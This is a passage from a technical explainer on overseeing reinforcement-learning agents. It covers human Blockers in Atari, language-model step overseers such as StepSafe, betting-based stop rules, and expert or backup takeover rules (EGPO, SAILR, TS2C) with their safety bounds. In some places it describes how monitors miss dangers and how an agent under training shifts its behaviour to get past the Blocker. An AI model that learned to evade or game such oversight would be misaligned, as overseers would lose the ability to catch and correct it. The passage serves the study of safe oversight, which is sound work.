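The human needed so little time only because the agent was still bad at avoiding catastrophes. After 200,000 frames, the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone at the bottom of the screen and attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent this careful would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days of watching around the clock, or eleven months at eight hours a day.

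Examples of danger therefore take longer to collect as the agent becomes safer. With the new agent, one example took about two minutes of watching, but with the careful one it would have taken 22 hours. The penalty for blocked actions makes this worse, because it teaches the agent to stop producing the examples needed to train the Blocker. In Space Invaders, after the human had blocked shots at the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and for many episodes never went under the other two. The researchers estimated that it would take 70 hours to collect examples at all three barriers. They avoided this by starting some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

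A faster learner can also increase the human's workload, because it stops making mistakes sooner. Saunders and colleagues suggest using an agent that explores aggressively at first, or one that has practised finding catastrophes in a simulator. The human could also take breaks while the agent is in familiar situations, but then a program has to decide when to call the human back without overlooking any new kind of danger.

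Some dangers appear only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent can die by walking off ledges in many rooms, and the algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all those rooms. The researchers estimated that overseeing the agent for that long would take a year or more of human time.

The formula covers only the examples needed to train a Blocker. Testing one can require many more. If a Blocker catches every one of n independent test examples, we can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than about 3/n of catastrophic actions. With 120 examples, that means a miss rate below 2.5 per cent. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 examples, which would require 111 hours of watching the new agent or seven and a half years of watching the careful one.

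A careful agent also needs the Blocker less often. If it attempts a catastrophe once every 100,000 frames and the Blocker misses 2.5 per cent of attempts, one catastrophe gets through every four million frames on average. This rate holds only if the agent stays careful, and the Pong agent did not.

Newer overseers can avoid much of the human labour. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to check each step another language-model agent is about to take. The overseer can let the action go ahead, ask for clarification or stop the agent. In each unsafe training run, labels mark when the risk first became visible, when the agent broke a rule, and the last step at which stopping it would still have prevented the harm. A language model supplies these labels, and other language models write new dangerous tasks of the kinds the overseer handles badly. This removes most of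 the human watching time in the Atari formula, and the supply of examples no longer depends on how often a well-behaved agent makes a mistake.

Reliability is still far below what the Atari scheme requires. On five safety benchmarks, the share of unsafe cases StepSafe caught exceeded the share of safe cases it wrongly flagged by 53 percentage points, compared with 46 for the best open-source alternative. StepSafe's miss and false-alarm rates therefore add up to 47 per cent.

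### Error bounds for a learned overseer

Test results on past cases do not guarantee what will happen in the next one. In *Learn then Bet*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove bounds that cover the next case for a program that decides when to stop a language-model agent. The program learns from complete runs, each labelled by whether the agent needed an intervention, and builds a monitor from simple conditions, such as whether the agent has repeated a failed action. At each step, the monitor either raises a flag or does not.

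A single flag is weak evidence, so the program adds up the evidence as if it were betting. It starts with a stake of 1. With the settings in their experiment, each flagged step multiplies the stake by about 1.066 and each unflagged step multiplies it by about 0.768. The program intervenes when the stake reaches 100. If the chance of a flag is never more than 78 per cent, the bet has no expected profit:

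0.78 × 1.066 + 0.22 × 0.768 ≈ 1

The chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most one in a hundred, however often the program checks.

However, the figure of 78 per cent came from the training runs and may not suit future ones, so the full theorem adds a term to account for this. If the learning term is 2 per cent and the betting term 1 per cent, the program will stop at most 3 per cent of the runs that did not need stopping. A similar bound covers runs that needed stopping but continued.

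Chen and colleagues tested the method on a coding agent that fixes software bugs, using 180 runs for learning and 120 for evaluation. The program stopped 29 of the 98 failing runs and wrongly stopped 3 of the 22 successful ones. With only 22 successes, the true false alarm rate could plausibly be from 3 to 35 per cent. The theorem does not narrow this range much, because the training data contained only 34 successes. Even if the learning procedure were perfectly stable, the learning term in the simplified bound would be about 34 per cent, with 90 per cent confidence.

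Missing 70 per cent of failures is acceptable for saving computing time, which was the aim of the experiment. A Blocker in Atari could not work this way, because the stake takes 73 steps to reach 100 even if the monitor raises a flag at every step, and the Pong paddle enters the forbidden zone in one step.

### When the agent keeps changing

The theorem also relies on assumptions that do not hold for an agent in training. Chen and colleagues assume that future runs resemble the observed ones, with no systematic shift in either the runs that need intervention or those that do not. They also keep the agent's policy fixed and freeze the monitor once it has learned. But the Pong agent updated its policy every 20 steps, and those updates shift its behaviour systematically, towards whatever earns rewards and gets past the Blocker. An error bound calculated for one version of the agent may no longer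 hold after the next update.

A monitor can still be useful in these conditions. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes one for robots that raises an alarm when a learned safety condition seems to be failing. Of 180 faulty runs, 83 left the safe region without intervention, and only 19 did when the robot stopped at the alarm. But stopping prevents the robot from completing its task, so the policy has to change. The monitor depends on the policy, so in one of the systems the researchers retrained both together.

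Recalibrating an overseer can cause trouble because the new calibration changes what the agent does. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a controller whose model has the direction of the controls reversed. In every calibration run, a simple policy happens to move the system away from danger. The researchers use the model's error in those runs to set a safety margin, which is correct for that policy. The margin fails for the new controller because it pushes harder in the direction that the model predicts is safe, which is really towards the danger.

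They collect new data after each update and limit how much the next update can increase the model's error. The safety margin includes an allowance for that increase, so the guarantee carries over from one policy to the next. Calculating the allowance requires knowing how strongly a change in the controller can affect the system's path.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) directly limit how far a new policy can depart from one known to be safe, by capping how much more likely it can be to take any action. If no action becomes more than twice as likely, the expected harm can at most double. They use the safe policy's records to find the highest cap that keeps the harm within a chosen limit.

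This works best when the agent's actions do not affect which situations it meets next, as when a program answers unrelated medical questions. In a game, small changes to the policy compound. If each action can become 1 per cent more likely, a particular sequence of 1,000 actions can become about 21,000 times more likely. To keep a useful guarantee, the policy would have to change very little between calibrations, but an agent that starts out playing at random has to change a great deal to learn the game.

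Each calibration also needs new labels. If a person has to supply them and the bound is meant to cover missed catastrophes, the labels must include new examples of danger. With the careful Pong agent, collecting each further set of 120 such examples would take another 110 days.

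## Taking over when the agent acts unlike the expert

A Blocker needs many examples of danger before it can recognise danger itself. An expert program that already drives well doesn't need these examples, because it can take over whenever the agent proposes an action the expert would almost never take. Peng and colleagues used this rule in Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO), their 2021 method.

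In each state, the expert program assigns a probability to every action. It takes over when

μ(a|s) < η

Here a is the action the agent proposes and η is a threshold the designer chooses. Steering and acceleration are continuous, so μ(a|s) is a probability density, which is high where the expert's choices cluster. If η is zero, the expert never takes over. As η rises, the expert accepts fewer actions and does more of the driving. Performance in Peng and colleagues' tests declined once η exceeded 0.05.

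This rule doesn't require anyone to define which situations are dangerous. Peng and colleagues also tried having the expert take over when the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. Agents trained that way reached the destination in 57 per cent of test episodes, compared with 85 per cent for EGPO, probably because it is hard to write rules for every dangerous situation.

### Learning from two drivers

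The training data includes driving by both the agent and the expert. EGPO trains the agent with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that can learn from an action no matter who chose it. One neural network estimates action values, and a second, the policy, shifts towards actions with high estimates while keeping its choices varied.

When the expert takes over, the agent's rejected action is never carried out, so no reward corrects its estimated value if that value is too high. For steps under takeover, EGPO therefore lowers the estimated values of the agent's actions and raises those of the expert's actions, a technique from conservative Q-learning. The success rate was 85 per cent with this technique and 80 per cent without it, a difference within the variation between runs.

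As on the toy road, rewards alone do not teach the agent to manage without rescues. EGPO therefore uses a third network to predict how many takeover steps will follow an action, and penalizes the agent for them. The penalty grows while episodes have more than 20 takeover steps and shrinks while they have fewer.

The agent can learn a lot from takeovers alone. When Peng and colleagues set every environment reward to zero, the agent still succeeded in 79 per cent of test episodes.

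### The driving results

Peng and colleagues used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates random road layouts with traffic and obstacles. They trained on 100 scenes and tested the agents, without the expert, on 50 new ones. Each run lasted about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving. These were the results in 2021:

| Driver | Success in tests | Safety violations per test episode |
|---|---|---|
| The expert program | 86% | 1.26 |
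| EGPO | 85% | 0.56 |
| Soft actor-critic with a penalty for collisions | 68% | 8.68 |
| Soft actor-critic with a limit on collisions | 65% | 2.21 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 21% | 1.71 |
| Conservative Q-learning from the expert's recorded driving | 72% | 0.24 |
| Direct imitation of the expert's recorded driving | 57% | 0.13 |

During training, EGPO kept violations close to zero. In the tests, its agent had fewer violations than the expert, possibly because the expert chooses partly at random, whereas the agent can settle on the better of the actions the expert accepts. The imitating agent had even fewer violations, but it averaged only 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for EGPO.

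EGPO's higher success rate may come mostly from faster learning. In Li and colleagues' later experiments, soft actor-critic with a collision penalty reached 82 per cent after a million steps. The 200,000 steps also do not include the expert's own training, which can take far longer. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025) used 20 million steps to train a similar expert for the same simulator.

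Newer methods have done better on safety. *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), which combines human guidance with further reinforcement learning, reports 0.16 violations per episode in MetaDrive, with a return close to EGPO's.

### Two ways an expert can let harm through

Peng and colleagues also tried EGPO with a person as the expert, on a single map. Training took 15,000 steps and caused about 6 violations, and the agent then succeeded in 90 per cent of tests. Soft actor-critic with a collision limit succeeded in 94 per cent, but its training took 185,000 steps and caused about 450 violations, six times as many per step.

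A person has no threshold η and takes over by judgement, which can fail. Li and colleagues' safety bound therefore rests on the two error rates described earlier, here called α and κ. It assumes that in every state:

- The expert's own action is unsafe with probability at most α.
- The expert misses a needed takeover with probability at most κ.

Their proof shows that

expected discounted number of unsafe steps ≤ [α + κ + αKγ/(1 − γ)] / (1 − γ)

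If the set of actions is finite, K is the largest number of actions the expert would accept in any one state. Even when K = 1, the bound is κ/(1 − γ) + α/(1 − γ)², which is 100κ + 10,000α at γ = 0.99.

The earlier direct count of unsafe steps, which gives at most (α + κ)/(1 − γ), is much lower.

| α | κ | Li and colleagues' bound, K = 1 | Direct count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 10.1 | 0.2 |
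| 0.001 | 0.01 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 100.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 101 | 2 |

The discounted total can't exceed 100, even if every step is unsafe, so the bound in the last two rows guarantees nothing. The bound also weights bad driving by the expert a hundred times more than inattention, whereas the direct count weights them equally.

The extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) comes from a simplification in the proof. The proof applies the performance-difference lemma to harm, so each step should contribute the expert's future risk from the next state minus that from the present one. Li and colleagues drop the subtracted term, which keeps the upper bound valid but makes it looser. The sum then includes a future risk of up to α/(1 − γ) at every step, although most of that risk was already present at the previous step.

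Their printed formula, which squares α in the last term, happens to be true as well, because the direct count is lower still.

Peng and colleagues' own theorem for EGPO assumes only α, the limit on how often the expert acts unsafely. It replaces κ with α/η because the expert has a density of at least η for every action it accepts. If many of those actions were unsafe, the expert would itself act unsafely more often than α. With α at 0.001 and η at 0.05, α/η is 0.02.

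However, that 0.02 is an area in the space of possible actions, and an agent can concentrate all its choices there. If steering and acceleration each range from −1 to 1, the area is half a per cent of the action space. An agent that always chose from it would act unsafely at every step, and the expert would never take over. The proof excludes this case only by treating the agent's probability density as if it could never exceed 1, which is true of probabilities over a finite list of actions but not of densities. This counterexample does not come from the literature.

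### Applying the assumptions to human drivers

In *HAIM-DRL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2024) restate both assumptions for human drivers. They argue that drivers may differ in when they take over and what they do next, as long as each meets both assumptions. They repeat the bound with the same squared term.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, one driver with seven years' experience supervised an agent in MetaDrive for about 65 minutes and controlled the car for 26 per cent of the steps. There were about 30 violations in 30,000 steps, and the agent succeeded in 85 per cent of tests. Li and colleagues' method, run for comparison, had almost the same number of violations and an 83 per cent success rate. Traffic flow improved more clearly. Huang and colleagues added a penalty for manoeuvres that slow the cars behind, which cut the disturbance rate from about 4 per cent to 2 per cent.

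Nobody measured α or κ separately in this experiment. The driver's own recorded trips had 0.03 violations per episode, which suggests a small α, but only in situations this driver would get into. The recordings contain no evidence about κ, because there was no agent to supervise.

With 30 unsafe steps in 30,000 during training, α + κ must be at least about 0.001. At a combined rate of 0.001, the direct count is 0.1 discounted unsafe steps. Li and colleagues' bound gives 0.1 if all the errors come from κ but 10 if they all come from α, so interpreting it requires knowing how the errors divide between the two.

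Both rates can also depend on the equipment. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) reports that, over 40,000 training steps with Li and colleagues' method, there were 42 violations with a steering wheel, 55 with a gamepad and 130 with a keyboard. Xue, An and Yan point out in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy* that network delays can make a remote operator's takeover late. They also note that a person's action probabilities are rarely available in practice. EGPO's exact rule therefore suits an expert program much better than a person. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the driver instead pressed a paddle to take over.

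### Likeness limits the return from both sides

A safety bound says nothing about how well the joint policy performs the task. Xue and colleagues (2023) prove a bound on its return for takeover rules based on likeness:

|J(b) − J(μ)| ≤ c · √(2x) · R/(1 − γ)²

Here c is the share of steps that the expert leaves to the agent, and R is the largest possible reward. The rule leaves a step to the agent only if the two policies are sufficiently alike, and x is the largest difference it allows. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical policies. (The published formula has a sign error in the term for x and weights the steps slightly differently.)

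The proof first bounds how much the expert's and the agent's action probabilities can differ at each step. It then adds up the effect of those differences on later states and rewards, as in the earlier bound on the difference between the joint policy and the agent alone.

The absolute value bars around J(b) − J(μ) mean the limit applies in both directions. The joint policy has to behave like the expert, so it cannot do much worse or much better than the expert.

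At γ = 0.99 the bound is too loose to predict an actual return, so it is more useful for showing the direction of the effect than its size. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, two returns can differ by at most 100, but with c = 0.95 and x = 0.01 the bound is about 1,340. To guarantee a difference of at most 10, x would have to be about 0.0000006, which would make the policies almost identical.

### The cautious expert behind a slow car

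Xue and colleagues give the example of a car stuck behind a slower one. The agent tries to overtake, but the expert prefers to follow. Pulling out is very unlikely under the expert's policy, so the expert takes over every time and the car never gets past.

Suppose following a slow car earns a reward of 0.5 per step, and overtaking it would let the agent earn 1 per step from then on. At γ = 0.99, following earns 50 in total and overtaking earns nearly 100. The joint policy earns 50 however good the agent's judgement is. The agent also receives a penalty whenever it tries to pull out, so it probably learns to follow the slow car and keeps doing so after the expert leaves.

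The same rule would stop an agent from pulling out into oncoming traffic. It does not distinguish this from safe overtaking, because it measures only how unusual an action is for the expert. An expert that compares the expected outcomes of its own action and the agent's can permit the safe overtaking, and in Xue and colleagues' simulation the agent then overtook.

Their experiments suggest that this limit matters in practice. When the expert had medium or low ability, agents trained with EGPO did not perform much better than the expert. Peng and colleagues had also found that experts with success rates of 60 and 30 per cent led to worse agents and more violations in training. They suspected a different cause, that a poor expert takes over erratically and confuses the agent, but both explanations could be true.

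EGPO did best in a pendulum task with only one control, where a small correction to the expert's action was enough. It struggled with two simulated walking robots, whose best actions were much further from the expert's. *Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (2026) likewise warns that overly conservative takeover rules may restrict exploration. Its lane-changing method reduces the expert's involvement as the agent becomes safer.

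### Why a less random expert takes over more

The number of takeovers under EGPO's rule also depends on how much the expert's actions vary. Suppose three experts all steer straight on average, but with different amounts of random variation. Steering ranges from −1 to 1, the variation follows a normal distribution, and η is 0.05.

| Standard deviation of the expert's steering | Largest deviation it accepts from the agent |
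|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.77 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 |
| 0.03 | 0.10 |

An agent that steers 0.2 to one side keeps control under the first two experts but loses it under the third. The less random an expert is, the more tightly its density concentrates around its preferred action, so the density falls below η closer to that action on either side. An expert that always takes exactly the same action would reject every other action.

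When Xue and colleagues replaced an expert trained with the PPO algorithm with a less random one trained with soft actor-critic, the new expert took over so often that EGPO performed very poorly. Frequent takeovers also widen the gap between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets alone.

If the expert varies its steering less where precision matters, as on a narrow bridge, its narrow range of actions can be a useful warning. But if the expert is less random everywhere because of how it was trained, the extra takeovers are unrelated to danger, and the designer would have to choose a new η for each expert.

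The rule in Xue and colleagues' theorem behaves differently because it depends on how probable the expert's actions are under the agent's policy, rather than the reverse. If the expert is very random, even an exact copy of it gives each action a low probability, so with a strict enough threshold the expert would take over from its own copy.

A takeover rule could instead measure how far the agent's action is from the expert's best action, a distance that does not depend on the expert's randomness. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this rule among existing ones, alongside EGPO's. The rule would still stop the agent from overtaking the slow car, since pulling out is far from what the cautious expert would do.

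## Taking over when a safe backup policy sees added risk

A takeover rule that compares how dangerous two actions are, rather than how similar they are, can let an agent overtake a slow car whenever overtaking is safe. Wagener and colleagues use such a rule in their 2021 method, SAILR (Safe Advantage-based Intervention for Learning policies with Reinforcement). The expert in SAILR is a backup policy that only has to be safe from the agent's starting state. It need not earn much reward, so it could just stop a robot and keep it still.

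The designer has to know which states count as failures, but doesn't need to know how actions affect the environment. A failure is permanent, and the agent receives no reward afterwards. All other steps give a reward between 0 and 1.

### Measuring added risk

The risk of an action is the chance of failure if the agent takes that action and the backup controls everything afterwards. It is a discounted action value that counts failures instead of rewards, so a failure t steps later counts as γᵗ. This equals the chance of failing in a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after every step. At γ = 0.99, such a run lasts about 100 steps on average. A failure that is certain to happen 500 steps later counts as a risk of only 0.7 per cent, so the guarantees offer little protection against distant dangers.

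Write F(s,a) for the estimated risk of an action and F(s,μ) for the average estimate over the backup's own choices. The backup takes over when the added risk exceeds the tolerance ε:

F(s,a) − F(s,μ) > ε

Consider the instructor who panics at the edge of the toy road and ends up in the ditch half the time. With γ at 0.9, the risks are:

| Learner's proposal | Risk of the proposal | Risk if the instructor acts | Added risk |
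|---|---|---|---|
| Drift in the centre | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 |
| Drift at the edge | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Steer at the edge | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 |

The instructor qualifies as a safe backup because they never fail when they start from the centre. With a tolerance of 0.1, the instructor takes over whenever the learner drifts but never when the learner steers.

Several earlier methods took over when the total risk was too high. Suppose a car is skidding and the backup would probably crash whatever the agent did first. A limit on total risk would still give the backup control, but SAILR's rule leaves the agent in control because none of its actions makes a crash under the backup more likely.

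### A takeover that ends the episode

After a takeover, the backup steers the real system to safety, but the learning algorithm receives a record in which the run ends at the rejected action with a reward of −1. This makes a takeover worse for the agent than a crash, which earns zero.

On the toy road with the flawless instructor, this makes the rewards depend on the learner's choice at the edge, which they did not before. Drifting there now earns −1, while steering there and at every later step earns 10. In the centre, a learner who still drifts at the edge gains 1 by steering once before drifting again. The gain was only 0.05 when the return included the instructor's rescue.

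The modified task has no separate safety constraint, so any ordinary learning algorithm can be used on it. Methods that maximize reward under a safety constraint have to balance two goals during training, which can make learning unstable.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, object that SAILR trains on a mixture of the agent's and the backup's steps without correcting for the resulting bias. But SAILR's published algorithm drops every step after the takeover, so this objection doesn't seem to apply. Discarding those steps wastes data, since a run with a takeover at the second step provides only two steps to learn from. Daneshmand and colleagues' method also learns from what happens after a takeover. Its reward-based updates adjust the agent's policy only for the choices the agent made itself, while a separate term trains the agent to copy the backup's actions from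 successful recoveries.

### The two guarantees

Both guarantees concern the learned policy, π̂, acting without the backup. In their simplest form, with a tolerance of zero and exact risk estimates, they are:

C(π̂) ≤ C(μ) + e

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + e

- C(π̂) and C(μ) are the chances of failure, from the starting state, of the learned policy and the backup.
- J is the return in the real task.
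- π\* is any policy we choose for comparison, such as the best one that meets a given safety limit.
- P is the probability that the backup would take over from π\* at least once in a run, discounted in the same way as failures.
- e is the training error, or how far the learned policy's return in the modified task falls below the best possible return there.

Suppose the backup would take over from the best policy in 1 per cent of runs. At γ = 0.99, the bound on lost return is 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 2, plus the training error. The maximum return is 100, so an agent with no training error loses at most 2 per cent of the maximum.

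The proof of the return bound moves from the real task to the modified one and back:

1. For π\*, each run with a takeover loses at most the penalty of 1 and all the reward it could have earned, which is at most 1/(1 − γ). The expected loss is therefore at most P × (1 + 1/(1 − γ)).
2. In the modified task, the learned policy's return is at most e below that of π\*.
3. Moving the learned policy back to the real task cannot reduce its return, because the penalty disappears and real rewards are never negative.

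The first step gives a multiplier of 101 at γ = 0.99, which the published theorem rounds up to 200. With the multiplier of 101, the example's loss is at most 1.01 plus the training error. If the backup would take over from π\* in half of all runs, the published bound reaches 100 and guarantees nothing.

### The price of overriding good behaviour

Suppose the reward on the toy road is now 1 for a step that ends at the edge and 0.6 for one that ends in the centre. The best policy repeatedly drifts to the edge and steers back, for a return of 8.1, without ever entering the ditch.

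The panicking instructor takes over the first time the learner drifts, even though the learner could steer back safely. The agent learns to stay in the centre and earns 6, which is 2.1 less than the better route would earn. More training cannot close this gap, because each attempt at the better route ends the episode with a penalty.

The flawless instructor allows the drift and takes over only if the learner drifts again at the edge. Wagener and colleagues prove a general version of this. Among the rules that achieve the lowest possible chance of failure, the one that uses the safest possible backup policy and that policy's exact risks leaves the agent the most freedom. If the best policy is itself perfectly safe, this rule never overrides it, so P is zero.

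*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) studies a program that overrides only those actions that could lead to a state from which no policy can be sure of avoiding failure. The paper proves that, in the long run, training with this program yields as high a return as the best perfectly safe policy. In its simulations, agents trained with the program committed no safety violations during training, and their final returns matched or exceeded those of agents trained without it.

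The guarantee holds only if the program stays in place after training. Takeovers carry no penalty, so an agent that drifts to the edge and is corrected earns as much reward as one that steers away on its own. An agent that is optimal with the program could therefore still drive into the ditch once the program is removed.

### Admissible risk estimates

The simple safety guarantee needs the backup's exact risks, which a designer rarely has. The general version works with estimates and measures how inconsistent they are with a number σ. A takeover rule is σ-admissible if, in every safe state and for every action, F(s,a) lies between 0 and γ and

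F(s,a) + σ ≥ c(s,a) + γ × the expected value of F(s′,μ)

Here s′ is the next state. The cost c is 1 in the state that records a failure and 0 in every other state. F is also set to 1 in the failure state. Under this condition, the estimated risk one step later, discounted and averaged over possible outcomes, can exceed the present estimate by at most σ. A rule with σ = 0 is called admissible.

For any agent, however badly it behaves, the joint policy then satisfies

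chance of failure during training ≤ F(start,μ) + (σ + ε)/(1 − γ)

The bound follows from applying the performance-difference lemma to failures. Each step can add at most σ of risk from an inconsistent estimate and ε from the tolerance. The published formula also caps σ + ε at 2γ. The deployed agent's bound is the same plus the training error.

The formula can exceed 1, but an earlier line of the proof gives a tighter bound that can't. If the backup's estimated risk at the start is zero, that bound is (σ + ε)/(1 − γ + σ + ε). At γ = 0.99 the two compare as follows:

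| σ + ε | Published bound | Tighter bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.08 | 8 | 0.89 |

Estimates that are too low and estimates that are too high affect the guarantee differently. If the estimates are too low, the condition fails unless σ increases, and the true risk of an action can exceed its estimate by up to σ/(1 − γ). Estimates that are too high can satisfy the condition with σ = 0, but they don't necessarily protect the agent. On the original toy road, with the flawless instructor, a tolerance of zero and a learner who always drifts:

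| Estimated risk | σ needed | When the instructor takes over | Tighter bound on failure | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: 0.9 for drifting at the edge, otherwise 0 | 0 | Every time the learner drifts at the edge | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 for every action | 0 | Never | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0 for every action | 0.9 | Never | 0.9 | 0.81 |

When every action has the same high estimated risk, none appears to add risk, so the instructor never takes over. The rule is admissible and the bound is correct, but the bound starts from an estimated risk of 0.9. A designer therefore has to check that the estimated risk at the starting state is low and that σ is small.

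The rule can also miss a dangerous action if it overestimates only the backup's risk, because the action then seems to add less risk. In one experiment, Wagener and colleagues guarded against this by training two neural networks to estimate each risk. They used the higher estimate for the proposed action and the lower one for the backup.

If every estimate is within δ of an admissible one, σ is at most (1 + γ)δ. At γ = 0.99, a σ of that size can add up to 199δ to the chance of failure, so the estimates must be accurate to about 0.00005 to keep the increase within one percentage point. Planning k steps ahead multiplies σ by γᵏ, but at γ = 0.99 a 16-step plan reduces σ by only about 15 per cent.

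SAILR can also refine its estimates during training, but each change alters the task the agent is learning. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this effect with a different takeover rule, also learned from data. The agent's rewards fell when the rule was first updated, then recovered as the agent adapted. In most test environments, the learned rule allowed about as many violations as a rule that used a true model of the environment.

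### Why the agent can be safe without the backup

The modified task penalizes the agent for triggering a takeover. The agent can always avoid this penalty, because the least risky action in any state is at most as risky as the backup's average choice, and the rule therefore allows it. The best policies for the modified task never trigger a takeover, so an agent that follows one behaves the same with or without the backup.

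Some other takeover rules let the agent reach a state where no action is permitted. Suppose an agent can either stay safe for no reward or collect 1 and enter a state where every action leads to failure. A rule that looks only one step ahead allows the agent to enter, then takes over. The penalty of 1 comes one step later, so at γ = 0.99 it reduces the return by only 0.99. The agent therefore gains 0.01 by entering, and it will fail once the backup is gone. A larger penalty removes this incentive, but discounting restores it if the failure is far enough in the future. SAILR's rule, with exact risks and a low tolerance, overrides the decision to enter.

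The backup may use controls that the agent lacks, such as an emergency stop. Wagener (2023), in *Machine Learning for Agile Robotic Control*, mentions a gantry that lifts a robot off the ground if the robot tilts too far. When the backup has such controls, the guarantee also assumes that in every reachable state where the agent could trigger a takeover, the agent has at least one action that would not trigger one.

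If training has not converged, the agent may still rely on the backup. On the original toy road, the learner who always drifts gets a return of zero in the modified task, where the best return is 10. The training error is therefore 10, which is too large for the safety bound to guarantee anything, and the car goes into the ditch without the instructor.

Even a small training error can make the safety guarantee useless, because returns go up to 100 at γ = 0.99 while the probability of failure cannot exceed 1. Suppose an agent earns the maximum reward except that it proposes a rejected action once in 10,000 steps. Its return in the modified task is about 99, so its training error is about 1. That error is only 1 per cent of the maximum return, but the safety bound then allows a failure probability of 1.

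This agent is much safer than the bound suggests. The proof contains a more useful inequality:

C(agent alone) ≤ C(joint policy) + the chance that the agent triggers a takeover

If a run fails without the backup, then with the backup present either the agent would have triggered a takeover or the same failure would have happened. For the agent in the example, the probability of the second case is only about 1 per cent.

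Before removing the backup, a designer could also use the inequality to test the agent by stopping training, leaving the backup on and counting the runs with a takeover. If there are none in 300 runs, we can be 95 per cent confident that removing the backup adds at most about one percentage point to the chance of failure in runs of that length. This holds only if the agent works in the same conditions after the backup is removed.

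A larger penalty also strengthens the safety guarantee, since the training error contributes e/K when the penalty has size K. The multiplier on P in the return bound becomes K + 1/(1 − γ). Raising K from 1 to 10 makes the safety term a tenth as large and raises the multiplier only from 101 to 110. But very large penalties make learning less stable, which may increase e.

### Simulated robots

Wagener and colleagues tested SAILR on two simulated robots. The first was a point that earned rewards for moving quickly around a circle of radius 5, but failed if it went more than 2.5 units left or right of the centre. Its backup policy was to brake. The second was the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot that earned rewards for speed and failed if one part of its body left a set height range. One version used a backup that planned 16 steps ahead.

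"Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention" compares SAILR with three methods that maximize reward under a safety constraint: Constrained Policy Optimization, a primal-dual method that adjusts the penalty for failures during training, and a version of the primal-dual method with a filter for risky actions. The results cover 10 runs of each experiment with the point robot and 8 with the half-cheetah.

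| | Point robot | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe runs during training | Far fewer than the other methods | Fewer by orders of magnitude |
| Return without the backup | Higher than the other methods | Similar to Constrained Policy Optimization |
| Safety without the backup | Better than the other methods | Consistently safe with the planning backup |

The paper shows the unsafe runs only as curves, without exact totals.

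The half-cheetah experiment also included a simpler rule that took over if the body was about to leave a slightly narrower height range at the next step. The agent had no failures during training but was consistently unsafe once it acted alone, probably because it could reach positions in which every action triggered a takeover. With this rule, the agent also needed a fairly large penalty to learn to be safe, whereas any penalty above zero was enough with the planning backup.

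A further test with the point robot showed how underestimating risk can cause failures. The backup's model used half the robot's true mass, so it predicted that the robot could brake from full speed in 1 unit of distance when it needed 2. When the risk estimate counted only actual failures, this error led to many more violations in training and a worse final agent. Also counting approaches within 0.5 units of the boundary led to far fewer violations and more stable learning.

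The main experiments used this more cautious kind of estimate, with tolerances of up to 0.08 for the point robot and 0.2 for the planning half-cheetah. If we treat these numbers as probabilities, the published bounds are 8 and 20, so the theorem doesn't explain the good results. The penalties were −2 for the point robot and −0.1 for the half-cheetah, instead of the theorem's −1, and the half-cheetah's penalty multiplies the training error in the safety bound by ten.

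### Removing the backup or keeping it

Some later methods also train agents to act without a backup. *CBF-RL* (2025) overrides unsafe actions during training and adds a reward term that discourages actions that need correcting. The trained robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the overrides, in simulation and on real hardware.

Other methods leave the protection on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same safety program in training and deployment, so the agent can learn to work with it and avoid unnecessary takeovers. *FAITH* (2026) also evaluates the agent and its safety program together, and gives the agent no reward for safety. These choices make sense if the protection takes little compute to run. SAILR's planning backup took a lot, with each training run lasting 24 hours on a 64-core server.

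A backup controller that is safe from a standing pose may be much less reliable in the positions where it has to take over. Daneshmand and colleagues tested a recovery controller that took over whenever a simulated robot moved too far from a standing pose, and they kept it on after training. Compared with training without it, the controller reduced falls during training by a factor of 255 on the half-cheetah, 43 on the four-legged Ant and 21 on a simulated Unitree Go1 robot dog. On Ant, 8.7 per cent of takeovers still ended in a fall, over 40 times the rate on the half-cheetah.

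## Taking over when an imperfect expert expects a better outcome

A backup policy that can only brake keeps an agent safe, but it doesn't help the agent earn rewards. An expert that compares actions by their expected return can help with both, even if it performs the task only moderately well. Xue and colleagues built their 2023 method, Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C), on this comparison. The expert takes over when

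V^μ(s) − Q^μ(s,π) > ε

The first term is the expected return if the expert drives from here. The second is the expected return if the agent chooses this one action and the expert drives afterwards, averaged over the actions the agent might choose. The agent's actions can differ from the expert's by any amount, as long as the expected loss is no more than ε.

### A floor without a ceiling

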